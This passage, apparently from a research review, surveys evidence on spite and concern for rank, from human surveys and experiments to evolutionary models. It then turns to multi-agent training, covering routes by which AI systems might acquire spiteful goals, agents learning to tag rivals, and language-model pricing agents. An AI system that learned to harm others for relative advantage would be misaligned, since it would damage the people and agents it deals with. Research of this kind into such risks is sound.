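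Luttmer's evidence is weakest on causation. When he compared the same people across the two waves, the estimate was about as large but only marginally significant. Among people who had stayed in the same area, the comparison was too imprecise to be useful.

The relationship between other people's income and a person's well-being also depends on how near they live. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) separates four ways in which other people's income might affect someone: through public goods, the cost of living, expectations about one's own future income, and direct feelings such as envy or altruism. Using American data, it finds that well-being and health are positively related to income in the immediate neighbourhood and negatively related to income in the wider region. Luttmer's areas are larger than most neighbourhoods, so the two results can both be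 right. A Dutch study by Kuhn and colleagues had the advantage that a lottery chose the winners at random, and it found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won.

Luttmer calls the result evidence of "spiteful egalitarianism", the economist Martin Feldstein's phrase for people who feel worse off when the rich get richer. But the data don't establish spite, since someone can be unhappy about a neighbour's new kitchen without wanting the neighbour to lose it.

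### Colleagues' pay

In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the salaries of all California state employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (*Inequality at Work*, 2011) used the site for an experiment at three campuses of the University of California. They emailed a random selection of employees to tell them about the site, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19% to almost 50%, and most of the new users looked up people in their own department.

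Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Employees above the median showed no detectable change. Because the email led only about 28% of recipients to look up salaries, the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large.

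Two to three years later, people in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, although the difference could be due to chance. The other results come from roughly one in five employees, those who answered the survey. To check whether the mere mention of pay inequality had upset people, Card and colleagues sent others a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. This email had no significant effect on the low-paid.

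This design separates envy from information about one's own prospects better than Luttmer's does. If low-paid employees cared only about their own future pay, they should have welcomed learning that colleagues earned more, since it suggests that the job can pay better. Instead, they took it as bad news. But the news could still have been bad for selfish reasons, for example if it meant a difficult fight with the employer over a raise.

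The experiment is less able to separate envy from a sense of unfairness. One of the three questions in the satisfaction score asked whether the employee's wage was set fairly, so employees who blamed the university could score lower without feeling any ill will towards colleagues. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the results look like a positive alpha with a beta near zero. An employee's rank in the department predicted the reaction better than the size of the pay gap did.

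### Aversion to last place

People who care about rank may care most about avoiding last place. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues tested this in *Last-Place Aversion* (2014) by randomly assigning participants to places in a ranking by money. Participants in last place accepted gambles that could move them up, while those in other places rejected such gambles. In another game, participants had to give money to the person one rank above or below them. Those in second-to-last place were the most likely to choose the richer person, since a gift to the person below could leave the giver last. The researchers found a similar pattern in survey data, where people who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it.

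The giving game isolates rank well, because the giver's own money stays the same whichever person they choose. But Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in a 2016 project that repeated laboratory experiments in economics. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020) also failed when they followed the original design, but they did find an aversion to last place when they kept each participant's rank fixed from round to round. Their paper, *Last Word Not Yet Spoken*, also reports a dislike of changes that reverse people's ranks, which affected most positions, not only the bottom ones. Aversion to last place may be real, but it seems to depend on the details of the game. The minimum-wage finding is weak support for it, because low-paid workers may also oppose an increase for fear of losing their jobs.

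### When everyone tries to get ahead

Concern for rank can make people worse off even if nobody wants to harm anyone. Suppose two neighbouring families can each spend $10,000 on a grander car, whose comfort is worth $4,000 to its owner. If only one family buys, being ahead is worth another $8,000 to them, and being behind costs the other family $8,000. If both buy, neither is ahead. The payoffs to one family are:

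| | Other family doesn't buy | Other family buys |
|---|---|---|
| Buys | +$2,000 | −$6,000 |
| Doesn't buy | $0 | −$8,000 |

Each family is better off buying, whatever the other does, so both buy. Each then has the same rank as before and is $6,000 worse off than if neither had bought. Economists call the $8,000 loss that a purchase imposes on the neighbours a positional externality.

A tax of $3,000 on the car would reverse the decision. A family that bought alone would lose $1,000, and a family whose neighbours had already bought would lose $9,000 by buying one too and $8,000 by not buying. Neither would buy, so nobody would pay the tax. Luttmer notes that, in general, taxes on consumption do less economic damage if consumption harms others in this way. If people care more about their rank in income than in leisure, as most of the surveys suggest, they will also work longer hours than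 they would if they could all agree to work less.

### Questionnaires about spite

Psychologists measure spitefulness more directly, by asking people how much they agree with statements about harming others even when they would be harmed too. The Spitefulness Scale, which Marcus and colleagues published in 2014, has 17 such statements. One is about being willing to take a punch if someone you dislike would then receive two. If every punch counts equally, whoever receives it, agreeing implies a w below −0.5, but only towards someone the person already dislikes.

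In *The Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) compared spitefulness with other hostile traits in 1,261 people. Spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy, so scores on the two traits shared a little over half their variation. It correlated at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. They attribute such overlaps to a general tendency to pursue one's own interests while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others.

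Psychopathy covers indifference as well as malice, so a callous person who would never pay to hurt anyone could still score high on it. Some of its overlap with spitefulness may also come from the use of questionnaires, since people willing to admit to one unpleasant trait may be readier to admit to others. The correlations are good evidence that people who describe themselves as spiteful also tend to describe themselves as callous and manipulative, but they don't show how many people would pay to harm a stranger.

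### Why stated answers and paid choices differ

A third to a half of respondents say they would give up income to be ahead, yet in the best-controlled experiments only a few per cent paid to destroy a stranger's money unprovoked. Lying is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because people tend to understate their concern for status. When Bottan and colleagues asked participants directly, they said they preferred others to think them poorer, but they predicted that most people would choose the opposite.

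Part of the explanation is that the survey question puts respondents far behind everyone else in the richer world, whereas many money-burning games start with equal amounts, which gives an envious person no reason to burn. Burning also takes money that a real person already has, unlike choosing an imaginary society. Even if people treated the two alike, the preference that Bottan and colleagues estimated would be too weak to make someone with an average income pay 1 to destroy 5. That requires a w below −0.2, and their estimate amounts to about −0.16 for such a person.

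Concern for appearances widens the gap. Someone who mainly wants to look rich gains little from burning other people's money anonymously, because nobody learns who came out ahead.

People who want to be ahead can also do so without harming anyone. In *Effort and Social Comparison*, D'Exelle, Habraken and Verschoor had groups of four people in Uganda count the zeros in tables of digits and paid them for each correct answer. After the first round, some learned how the other three had done. Those who had done badly then worked more carefully and earned more, which narrowed the gaps within groups. When participants could also destroy each other's earnings, the high performers, who were the main targets, began to work more carefully too, and the gaps no longer narrowed.

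## The theory of when selection favours spite

A spiteful agent accepts a loss in order to harm others, so theorists ask how selection could favour spite. Selection here means any process that makes the more successful kinds of agent more common, such as reproduction, people copying whoever does well, or a training algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring programs. It can favour spite when agents compete in small groups, because an agent that harms its rivals gets ahead of them if they lose more than it does. It can also favour spite when others know who is spiteful and back down.

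### Small populations

Suppose N agents meet in random pairs, and all of them start with the same payoff. A mutant, meaning an agent with a new kind of behaviour, pays c to lower its partner's payoff by h. The mutant always loses c. Each of the other agents has a 1/(N − 1) chance of being its partner, so each loses h/(N − 1) on average. The mutant does better than the others when

c < h/(N − 1)

With N = 5 and h = 20, the threshold is 5. If a mutant gives up 4 to harm the other four, they lose 5 each on average. All five are worse off than before, but selection depends only on relative payoff, and the mutant is now ahead of the others.

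The threshold stays the same as spiteful agents become more common. When there are M spiteful agents, an ordinary agent can meet any of them, but a spiteful agent can meet only M − 1 because it cannot meet itself. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, likens this to sampling without replacement. Whatever the value of M, a spiteful agent has one fewer potential attacker, which reduces its losses by h/(N − 1) on average. In the example, spite therefore spreads until all five agents lose 4 by attacking and 20 by being attacked in every round.

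An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rare mutants cannot displace once everyone uses it. The biologist John Maynard Smith defined the idea for infinite populations. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to finite populations and gave the general result that a stable strategy there both raises an agent's own payoff and lowers its competitors' payoffs. The second tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

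The result can also be written as a weight on the other's payoff. An agent with weight w gives up c of its own payoff to reduce another's by h when c is below −w × h, so selection among N agents favours those who act as if w were −1/(N − 1). This weight is −0.25 among five agents and −1 between two. Giving up 1 to destroy 5 is an advantage in groups of five or fewer. When w is −1, an agent cares only about its lead. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) use this link in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* to find stable strategies by solving a game in which each player's payoff is the difference between the two original payoffs.

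In a population of 1,001, selection favours inflicting a harm of 20 only if the actor loses less than 0.02, so the effect nearly vanishes. Harm that takes nothing from the actor is an exception. *Evolutionary stability for large populations* (Neill, 2004) shows that some strategies that are equally good in an infinite population are not equally good in any finite one. By Neill's criteria, agents who harm others at no loss to themselves eventually replace harmless ones, however large the population. But Neill leaves out random fluctuations, which would probably outweigh such a small advantage.

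Harm that occurs only when two spiteful agents meet, such as injuries from fighting, also limits spite. In one of Heydon's models, cooperative agents give their partners a benefit, and spiteful agents lose 0.1 by withholding it. With 100 agents and a withheld benefit worth 25, spite takes over. If two spiteful agents also lose 1 each whenever they meet, Heydon's formulas imply that spite stops spreading once about 16 of the 100 agents are spiteful.

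Biologists disagree about whether to call any of this spite. Suppose the five agents in the first example start with 100 each and leave five surviving offspring between them, in proportion to their payoffs. After the harm, the mutant has 96 and the others average 95, so the mutant leaves about 1.008 offspring instead of 1. Patel and colleagues would call the harm selfish because it increases the mutant's own offspring, but either a desire for others to lose or a desire to come first would still produce it.

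### Local competition in large populations

Population size matters because it determines what share of its competitors an agent can affect. If agents compete mainly with the partners they interact with, spite can spread even in an infinite population.

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed the usual model of selection, in which a type spreads if it earns more than the population average. In their model, two agents meet, and whichever does worse may switch to the other's type. They also considered mixtures of the two processes. If L is the weight on one-on-one comparisons, from 0 to 1, their equations imply that a type that gives up c of its own payoff to do h of harm spreads when c is less than L × h. An L of 0.25 has the same effect as a population of five.

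Morgan and Steiglitz's main example is the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of fights over a resource. Two Doves share the resource, a Hawk takes it all from a Dove, and two Hawks fight at a cost. They simulated 1,000 agents with a resource worth 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6. The population settled at 667 Hawks with L at 0, 815 with L at 0.1, and all 1,000 with L at 0.2. The average payoff fell from about 0.07 with L at 0 to −0.1 with L at 0.2. They expect L to be small in nature, but in this game a small L is enough to change the outcome.

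Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's idea to small sets of players such as neighbouring countries. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions of resources that ordinary payoff-maximisers would accept, and fight instead. The assumption of selection is weak here, because countries are replaced or copied much less regularly than animals.

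### Spite and fair offers

In the ultimatum game, spite can make fair offers more common. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) studies a version in which the proposer either splits 1 unit equally or keeps 0.9. Responders either accept every offer or reject unfair ones. A responder who rejects an unfair offer loses 0.1 and deprives the proposer of 0.9.

Forber and Smead assume that with probability r an agent meets someone of a different type, and otherwise meets someone at random. Costly harm spreads if r is above c/h, which is 1/9 here. In a small population r is 1/(N − 1), so this is the same condition as before. For each value of r, they ran 10,000 simulations, starting each one from a random mixture of types.

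| How the population ended up | r = 0 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes and accepts unfair offers | 71% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone makes fair offers | 29% | 27% | 27% | 24% |
| A mix of spiteful and fair agents | 0% | 14% | 73% | 76% |
| Average share of fair offers | 29% | 34% | 61% | 44% |

Spiteful agents make unfair offers but reject the ones they receive. This strategy undermines populations where everyone makes and accepts unfair offers. It doesn't work against fair proposers, because rejecting half of the unit takes as much from the rejecter as from the proposer and so gives no relative advantage. Fair offers therefore spread, but at high values of r their share falls again because there are more spiteful agents, who make unfair offers themselves.

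These rejections are hard to interpret as punishment for breaking a norm, since unfair offers are common and the agents that reject them also make them. The spiteful type resembles the participants in Yamagishi and colleagues' study who rejected unfair offers but behaved selfishly in other games. Group size alone is unlikely to explain such people, because a group of 30 gives an r of about 0.03, and even 0.05 made almost no difference in the simulations. Forber and Smead also suggest that dealings between rival groups could raise r, which is a more plausible explanation for groups of realistic size.

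### Spite as a commitment

Spite can also be advantageous in a large population if others know about it. For example, two firms might sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(120 − y − x).

This is one case of a game with the payoff

x(ky + m − x)

where x is a player's own effort, y is the other's, and k is the effect of the other's effort on one's own payoff. For the two firms, m is 120 and k is −1. Each player maximises own + w × other, and both players know both weights. Selection then acts on the weights, according to the payoffs that players actually earn.

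To find the stable weight, start with how a player with weight w chooses x. Utility is highest where

m + ky − 2x + wky = 0

A partner with the same weight follows the same rule, so when x rises by one unit, the partner changes y by k(1 + w)/2. Now consider the x that would earn the player the most, allowing for this reaction. It satisfies

m + ky − 2x + kx × k(1 + w)/2 = 0

If a player's weight already leads them to this x, no mutant with a different weight can earn more. When the two players are alike, x equals y and the two equations match if w = k(1 + w)/2, which gives

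w = k/(2 − k)

For k = −1, the stable weight is −1/3. Each player then chooses an effort of 3m/8 and earns 3m²/32, whereas two selfish players choose m/3 and earn m²/9. For the firms, that means profits of 1,350 each instead of 1,600. These are one firm's profits in all four combinations:

| | Rival is selfish | Rival is spiteful (w = −1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is selfish | 1,600 | 1,296 |
| Firm is spiteful (w = −1/3) | 1,728 | 1,350 |

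A firm earns more by being spiteful, whether its rival is selfish or spiteful. A selfish rival knows that the spiteful firm will produce a lot, so it cuts its own output from 40 to 36. The spiteful firm produces 48 and sells at a price of 36, instead of the 32 it would get if the rival had not cut back. If the rival is spiteful, a firm that is also spiteful avoids being the one that cuts back. Both firms would earn more if both were selfish, but neither gains by becoming selfish alone.

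The spite has to be genuine for this to work. Once the rival has cut its output to 36, a selfish firm would do best to produce 42, not 48. A rival who knew that the firm was selfish would expect this and would not cut so far. The spiteful firm produces 48 because it values the rival's loss as an end in itself, although spite became common only because it was profitable.

With a positive k, the same formula gives altruism, because a partner who expects more effort responds with more effort. If k is 0.5, for example, w is 1/3. More generally, the outcome depends on whether extra effort by one player makes the other's effort less or more worthwhile. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the game of Chicken as an example where it becomes less worthwhile, since the more likely one driver is to go straight, the less the other gains by doing so.

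### Whether evolution reaches these weights

A weight can resist mutants even if a population would not reach it by small steps. *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026) examines this with a model in which weights change gradually as people copy those who earn more. In the x(ky + m − x) game, the population moves to a weight of k/(2 − k) and stays there for any k between −1 and 1 except 0. The paper's formulas give the same result at k = −1, so a population can also reach the two firms' spite by small steps.

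They then studied a game in which people work towards a shared good. If one person's work can easily replace another's, negative weights evolve, because partners contribute more when they know someone will contribute little. If each person's work makes the others' work more valuable, positive weights evolve. In simulations of pairs, the weight settled at −0.25 when work was fairly easy to replace. When work was even easier to replace, the weight approached −0.67 before the population split into groups with different weights.

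Such splits could help explain why people in the same society differ so much in spitefulness, although Cheikbossian and Peña cannot say how split populations develop in the long run. In larger groups, splits are less likely and weights are closer to zero. In one setting, a population playing in pairs approached a weight of about −0.5 and then split, while one playing in groups of four settled at about −0.2.

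### Hidden preferences, fixed actions and secret allies

The commitment argument assumes that players know each other's preferences. If a firm is spiteful but its rival cannot tell, the rival will produce 40 as usual. The spiteful firm then produces about 47 and earns 1,556 instead of 1,600, so selection favours selfishness. The small-population result doesn't need this assumption, because harming others gives an advantage there whether or not anyone expects it.

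DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton reply in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022) that players can learn each other's preferences over repeated encounters, and they cite theorems that give conditions for this. They grant that players often have reasons to deceive. Repeated encounters may also make the problem worse by giving a selfish player time to build a false reputation for spite, so the reply works best where preferences are hard to fake.

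Another difficulty is that an agent could ignore its rival's preferences. A firm that is known always to produce 40 will not cut its output in response to a spiteful rival, which earns only 1,556 against it, less than another firm producing 40 would. Selection also does not remove a firm that always produces 45 from a spiteful population, because it earns 1,350 against spiteful firms, exactly what they earn against each other. If such firms became common by chance, a selfish newcomer could respond to their 45 by producing 37.5 and earn 1,406, more than the 1,350 they earn against each other.

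DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that once fixed actions are possible, the selfish and spiteful outcomes are both only weakly stable, because some mutants can do equally well. They then add a small penalty for working out a best response to each partner. However small the penalty, the only stable strategy left in a single game is to play the selfish action every time.

Spiteful populations might also lose out to mutants who cooperate with each other. Suppose some firms produce 45 against spiteful rivals but only 30 against their own kind, whom they can recognise. They earn 1,350 against spiteful firms, the same as everyone else, and 1,800 against each other, so they spread. Game theorists call this the "secret handshake". Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if every possible preference can arise and others can see it, a stable population must be efficient, meaning that no one could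 do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual spite is inefficient because both firms would earn more if each produced 30.

DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that recognising allies takes more thinking than treating everyone alike. Rare mutants incur a penalty for this extra thinking in every encounter but hardly ever meet each other, so they fall behind. The proof covers populations that always play the selfish action in a single game, and they offer only a conjecture for spite across several games. A small penalty also gives little protection if the mutants arrive together. In the firms' game, a penalty of 4.5 would stop them only while they made up less than 1% of the population, because each meeting between allies earns each of them 450 more.

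### One preference for many games

A fixed action requires little learning in one game, but an agent that faces many games needs to learn a separate action for each, whereas a single preference can cover all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this difference to explain how spite and altruism could still survive.

In their model, an agent incurs a penalty for each fixed action it learns. An agent with a preference incurs this penalty once, for its weight w, plus a small penalty for working out best responses. With two games, a preference has a lower total penalty than two separate actions if the penalty for learning the second action exceeds the penalty for the extra thinking. But the agent must use the same w in both games, even if it suits only one.

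DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 agents playing two versions of the x(ky + m − x) game with different values of k. In each round, agents usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. When the penalty for learning an action was large enough, populations settled on a single weight. If k was near zero in one game and strongly negative or strongly positive in the other, the weight had the same sign as the k that was far from zero.

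When one game had a k of −0.75 and the other 0.05, agents became spiteful even if the first game was a small part of what they played, and raising its share above about 10% hardly changed the weight. They were just as spiteful in the second game, where a slightly positive weight would have suited them better. When they played games with k values of −0.5 and 0.5 equally often, though, they became mildly altruistic.

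The penalties assumed for learning and thinking are the weakest part of this argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for learning an action at roughly the lowest level that reliably produced a single preference. At 0.001 or 0.002, it was only about 1% or less of typical payoffs, but 100 to 200 times the penalty for the extra thinking. They argue that working out best responses mainly takes effort at the start, while separate rules take new effort in each setting. That is plausible, but they have no measurements of either. Their agents also cannot learn a rule such as "be spiteful only towards competitors", which would need more than one weight but less than a separate rule for each game.

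They suggest that the argument could apply to reinforcement learning, because training often penalises complicated behaviour and neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Agents trained together might therefore learn a general preference instead of many separate habits. For the preference to be spiteful, though, the other agents would have to recognise the spite and respond to it.

### Four routes to spite in training

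The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could give an AI system a spiteful goal. One is through commitment: training might favour a spiteful agent because others expect it to accept large losses in a conflict and so give in to its demands. Games like Chicken would encourage this, as the two firms' game does.

Spite could also be a direct proxy for reward, meaning a goal that leads to high scores without changing how others behave. If developers keep whichever agent in a group scores highest, harming the others helps an agent survive, for the same reason as in Schaffer's small populations. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss, wanting to win and wanting the opponent to lose lead to the same actions, so training on such games alone cannot separate the two goals. This route needs fewer assumptions than commitment because nobody has to know what the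 agent wants. Researchers have looked for the same effect in simulations of agents trained together.

An AI system could also learn spite from people's judgments or behaviour. The Center's example is a system trained to imitate someone who often retaliates even when doing so brings no benefit.

The last route is faulty generalization, in which a goal that worked in training leads to harm elsewhere. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. If none defect, they never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. An agent might also come to value punishment for its own sake, since "harm defectors" may be simpler to learn than when punishment deters. The Center suggests a possible human parallel in revenge, which may have evolved as a deterrent. People in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again.

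## Harm to rivals in multi-agent training

Schaffer's argument implies that agents will harm their rivals if they copy whoever does best, but not if each one learns only from its own results. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) compares these two kinds of learning in a simulated market where several firms sell the same product and the price falls as their total output rises. The firms choose their output with a genetic algorithm, a search method that copies high-scoring rules, recombines them and occasionally changes one at random.

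In one version, each firm has a single rule, and the algorithm copies rules from the more profitable firms to the others. These firms ended up at the competitive output, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit. In the other version, each firm has its own set of rules and compares only its own results. These firms ended up at the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

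### Why copying the winner leads to overproduction

Suppose there are two firms with no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| Firm A makes | Firm B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium. If firm A moves from 4 to 5, it loses 1 and firm B loses 4. A now earns more than B, so B copies it. The same thing happens when A moves from 5 to 6. At 6 each, a firm that cut back to 5 would earn 5 instead of nothing, but its rival would earn 6 and so would not copy the cut. A firm that learned alone would have seen its profit fall from 16 to 15 after the first move and gone back to 4.

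Both firms sell at the same price, so whichever sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost. This is true for any number of firms. Extra output hurts every rival, so adding firms doesn't dilute the harm as it does under the h/(N − 1) condition, where only one randomly chosen partner is harmed.

Vriend calls this a spite effect, but only its consequences are spiteful. Each rule is a quantity to produce, and nothing in the firm represents a wish for the rival to lose. Buyers also gain, since they get 12 units for free instead of 8 units at 4 each.

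Other economists disputed Vriend's finding that lone learners reach the Nash equilibrium. Jasmina Arifovic had found in 1994 that firms reached the competitive output under both kinds of learning. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) varied the algorithm and the market, and concluded that Vriend's lone learners reached the Nash equilibrium only because of how they scored their rules, combined with a particular cost function.

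Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, explain how the outcome depends on the way a firm scores its rules. A firm can score a rule it hasn't used by what the rule would have earned at last period's price. At a price of 4, making 4, 5 or 6 units appears to earn 16, 20 or 24. This calculation ignores the fall in price that the extra output would cause, so the firm expands until the price equals its cost. If the firm instead scores each rule by the profit it earned when it used that rule, it finds that 5 units earn 15 rather than 20, and it can settle at the Nash equilibrium.

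Vriend's contrast holds if firms can discover how their own output affects the price. But overproduction alone is poor evidence of competition for rank, because a firm that overproduces by miscalculation does its rivals the same damage.

Developers of AI systems use both ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts each agent according to its own reward, and population-based methods, which copy the agents that score highest. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used a population-based method in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave twenty agents the same language model but different standing instructions, and paid them to do arithmetic. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with one that had an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a market that charged for the length of the output and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell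 from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds, although the agents never learned how the market paid them.

These agents could not affect each other's earnings, so the experiment could not have produced spite. It would directly test Schaffer's theory if agents could also pay to reduce a rival's balance.

### Tagging rivals when food is scarce

In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind published two experiments in which agents learned to disable each other. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error from their own rewards, not by copying the winner.

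Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to gather apples worth 1 each, which grew back after a delay. Each agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits carried no reward or penalty for either agent. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer.

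A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose an agent can remove its rival for 25 steps by spending 3 steps aiming. If one apple appears every two steps and the agents share them equally, each gets a quarter of an apple per step. An agent that stops to aim gives up 0.75 apples, then gains an extra 6.25 while the rival is gone. If apples are so plentiful that each agent can collect one per step even with the rival present, an agent that aims loses 3 apples and gains nothing.

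A sufficiently spiteful agent would attack even when food is plentiful. Tagging a rival there means giving up 3 apples to make the rival lose 25, which an agent would do if its weight w on the rival's apples were below −0.12. Leibo and colleagues' agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant, even those that gave the most weight to future rewards. In other conditions, these far-sighted agents were the more aggressive ones, as one would expect if they attacked to get more apples later. This is strong evidence that the harm was instrumental.

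Agents with larger networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues say this is because learning to aim at a moving rival takes more capacity than learning to pick apples. More capable agents may therefore do more harm simply because they can carry out attacks that weaker agents would fail at.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put larger groups on a field where stripped patches never grow back. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty. The agents went through three phases:

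- For about 900 episodes, they got better at finding apples and stopped tagging each other, since it did nothing for them.
- They then became so efficient that they stripped the field. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- From about episode 1,500, they discovered that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for themselves. They tagged more and more, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

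The harvest recovered because some agents were out of the game at any time, and the rest picked apples more slowly than they grew back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the field much less sustainably. In another version, only one of twelve agents could tag. It learned to guard a territory, kept the apples there growing and collected more than the others. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many others tagged, but the group's total was highest when seven members did not tag.

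As training went on, agents tagged each other even when apples were more abundant, which is harder to explain as harm for gain. They may have learned that removing rivals early protects later harvests, or they may have carried a habit into situations where it no longer helped them. Testing the trained agents in a field with unlimited apples would help to decide between these explanations.

### Envy and guilt as part of the reward

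Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, built envy and guilt into their agents' rewards. The weight on envy, alpha, was 5 in the most successful runs. With five agents, an envious agent therefore loses 5/4, or 1.25, for each unit by which another agent is ahead. Fining another agent takes 1 from the agent that issues the fine and 50 from the agent it fines. If one rival is 10 ahead and nobody else is ahead, an envious agent that fines the rival loses 1 but removes a penalty of 12.5. An agent rewarded only for its own apples would just lose 1.

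In the game where agents can strip the field, a single envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the others harvest sustainably. The greediest agents were ahead, so it fined them just as they overharvested. But the fines destroyed a huge amount of reward. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty, it stopped helping, because the fines no longer came soon after the overharvesting.

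In their second game, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted river. Envy did not help there, because fining an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean. Guilt, the penalty for being ahead, worked better because cleaning produces apples for everyone else and so reduces the cleaner's lead. When all five agents in a group had this penalty, two of them regularly cleaned. Agents with the penalty were easy to exploit, though, so it worked only when most of the group had it.

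Hughes and colleagues also ran a small test that resembles money burning. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and the one with half as many apples could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Pressing it brought the poorer agent no apples. Agents rewarded only for their own apples never pressed it, but envious agents did.

The agent is rewarded for this harm in itself. But the researchers wrote the envy into the reward, so the test doesn't show whether agents acquire such values on their own. It also covers only a poorer agent facing a richer one, so it can't separate envy from more general spite.

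### Social rewards chosen by selection

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used selection to shape the social part of the reward. A population of 50 agents played the same two games in groups of five. Each agent was rewarded for its apples and also received a reward from a very small neural network, whose inputs were the recent or expected earnings of all five players. The network could evolve to add or subtract reward when others did well. The agents learned how to play during their games, while selection slowly changed the reward networks.

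When each agent had its own network and selection favoured agents that earned the most for themselves, groups in the river game did no better than without the networks, collecting almost nothing. Groups in the other game did only moderately better. When all five players shared a network and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most, groups did about as well as those with the hand-written penalties. Individually selected networks also worked well if the researchers grouped cooperative agents together.

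Of the agents in these experiments, the individually selected networks are the most likely to become spiteful on their own, since copying the highest earners rewards a relative advantage. But spite had little chance of emerging, because fining another agent brought almost no relative advantage. A fine reduces the reward of the agent imposing it by 1 and the target's by 50. In a population of 50, this lowers the average of the other 49 by about 1.02, so the agent imposing the fine gains only about 0.02 relative to them, before counting the time spent aiming. In a population of five, the same fine would lower the average of the other four by 12.5.

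In the harvesting game, agents with individual networks fined each other more than agents with the best shared networks did. That could be spite, but fines may also keep competitors away from a patch. Looking at the individual networks' weights might settle which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues report only the weights of the shared networks. In this game, the shared networks' two final weights were large and had opposite signs, which the researchers think helped agents stop each other from overharvesting. Part of an agent's reward may have fallen as others earned more, but selection favoured these networks because they raised the whole group's earnings.

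### Language models that answer price cuts

More recent work studies language models that set prices rather than agents that gather apples. Firms can keep prices high together only if they punish any member that undercuts the others. High prices alone don't show whether firms would punish undercutting, since they may also overcharge out of habit or misunderstanding.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured punishment by forcing a firm to cheat. They copied a running two-firm market, made one firm in the copy cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the other firm's next prices in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so differences came from the forced cut, apart from slight randomness in running the models. If both firms were charging 1.81 and one was forced down to 1.63, a rival that also dropped to 1.63 would have matched the cut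 in full. A firm maximising only its current profit would match a little over a third of the cut.

They used this test on small language models trained by reinforcement learning against three kinds of rival. Afterwards, each model played against a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | What the model learned | Its response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Charge a fixed amount above cost | Almost none |
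| A firm that copies the model's last price | Keep the price high | None, so cutting pays |
| A firm that often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | Full match |

In the last two rows, the copies could settle on the same high prices and earn about 1.5 times the Nash profit. Only the models trained against the undercutting firm made cheating unprofitable, and they did so in 4 of 9 runs, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the true share is 14% to 79%. The punishment was also weak, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

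The models followed price rises as well as cuts, so they seem to have learned to copy price changes rather than to punish. In training, matching a cut increased their reward in the next period. Models trained to care only about the current period matched only about a tenth of a forced cut.

None of the language models learned on its own to harm a rival at a real cost to itself. If the model had started a price war, by charging well below both the Nash price and the rival's cut price, the rival would have stopped undercutting it for ten periods. Early in a game, this would have earned the model more than matching the cut did. But in each of the nine runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too seldom to learn from. Simpler learning programs, which tried every price and had 30 times as much experience, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs.

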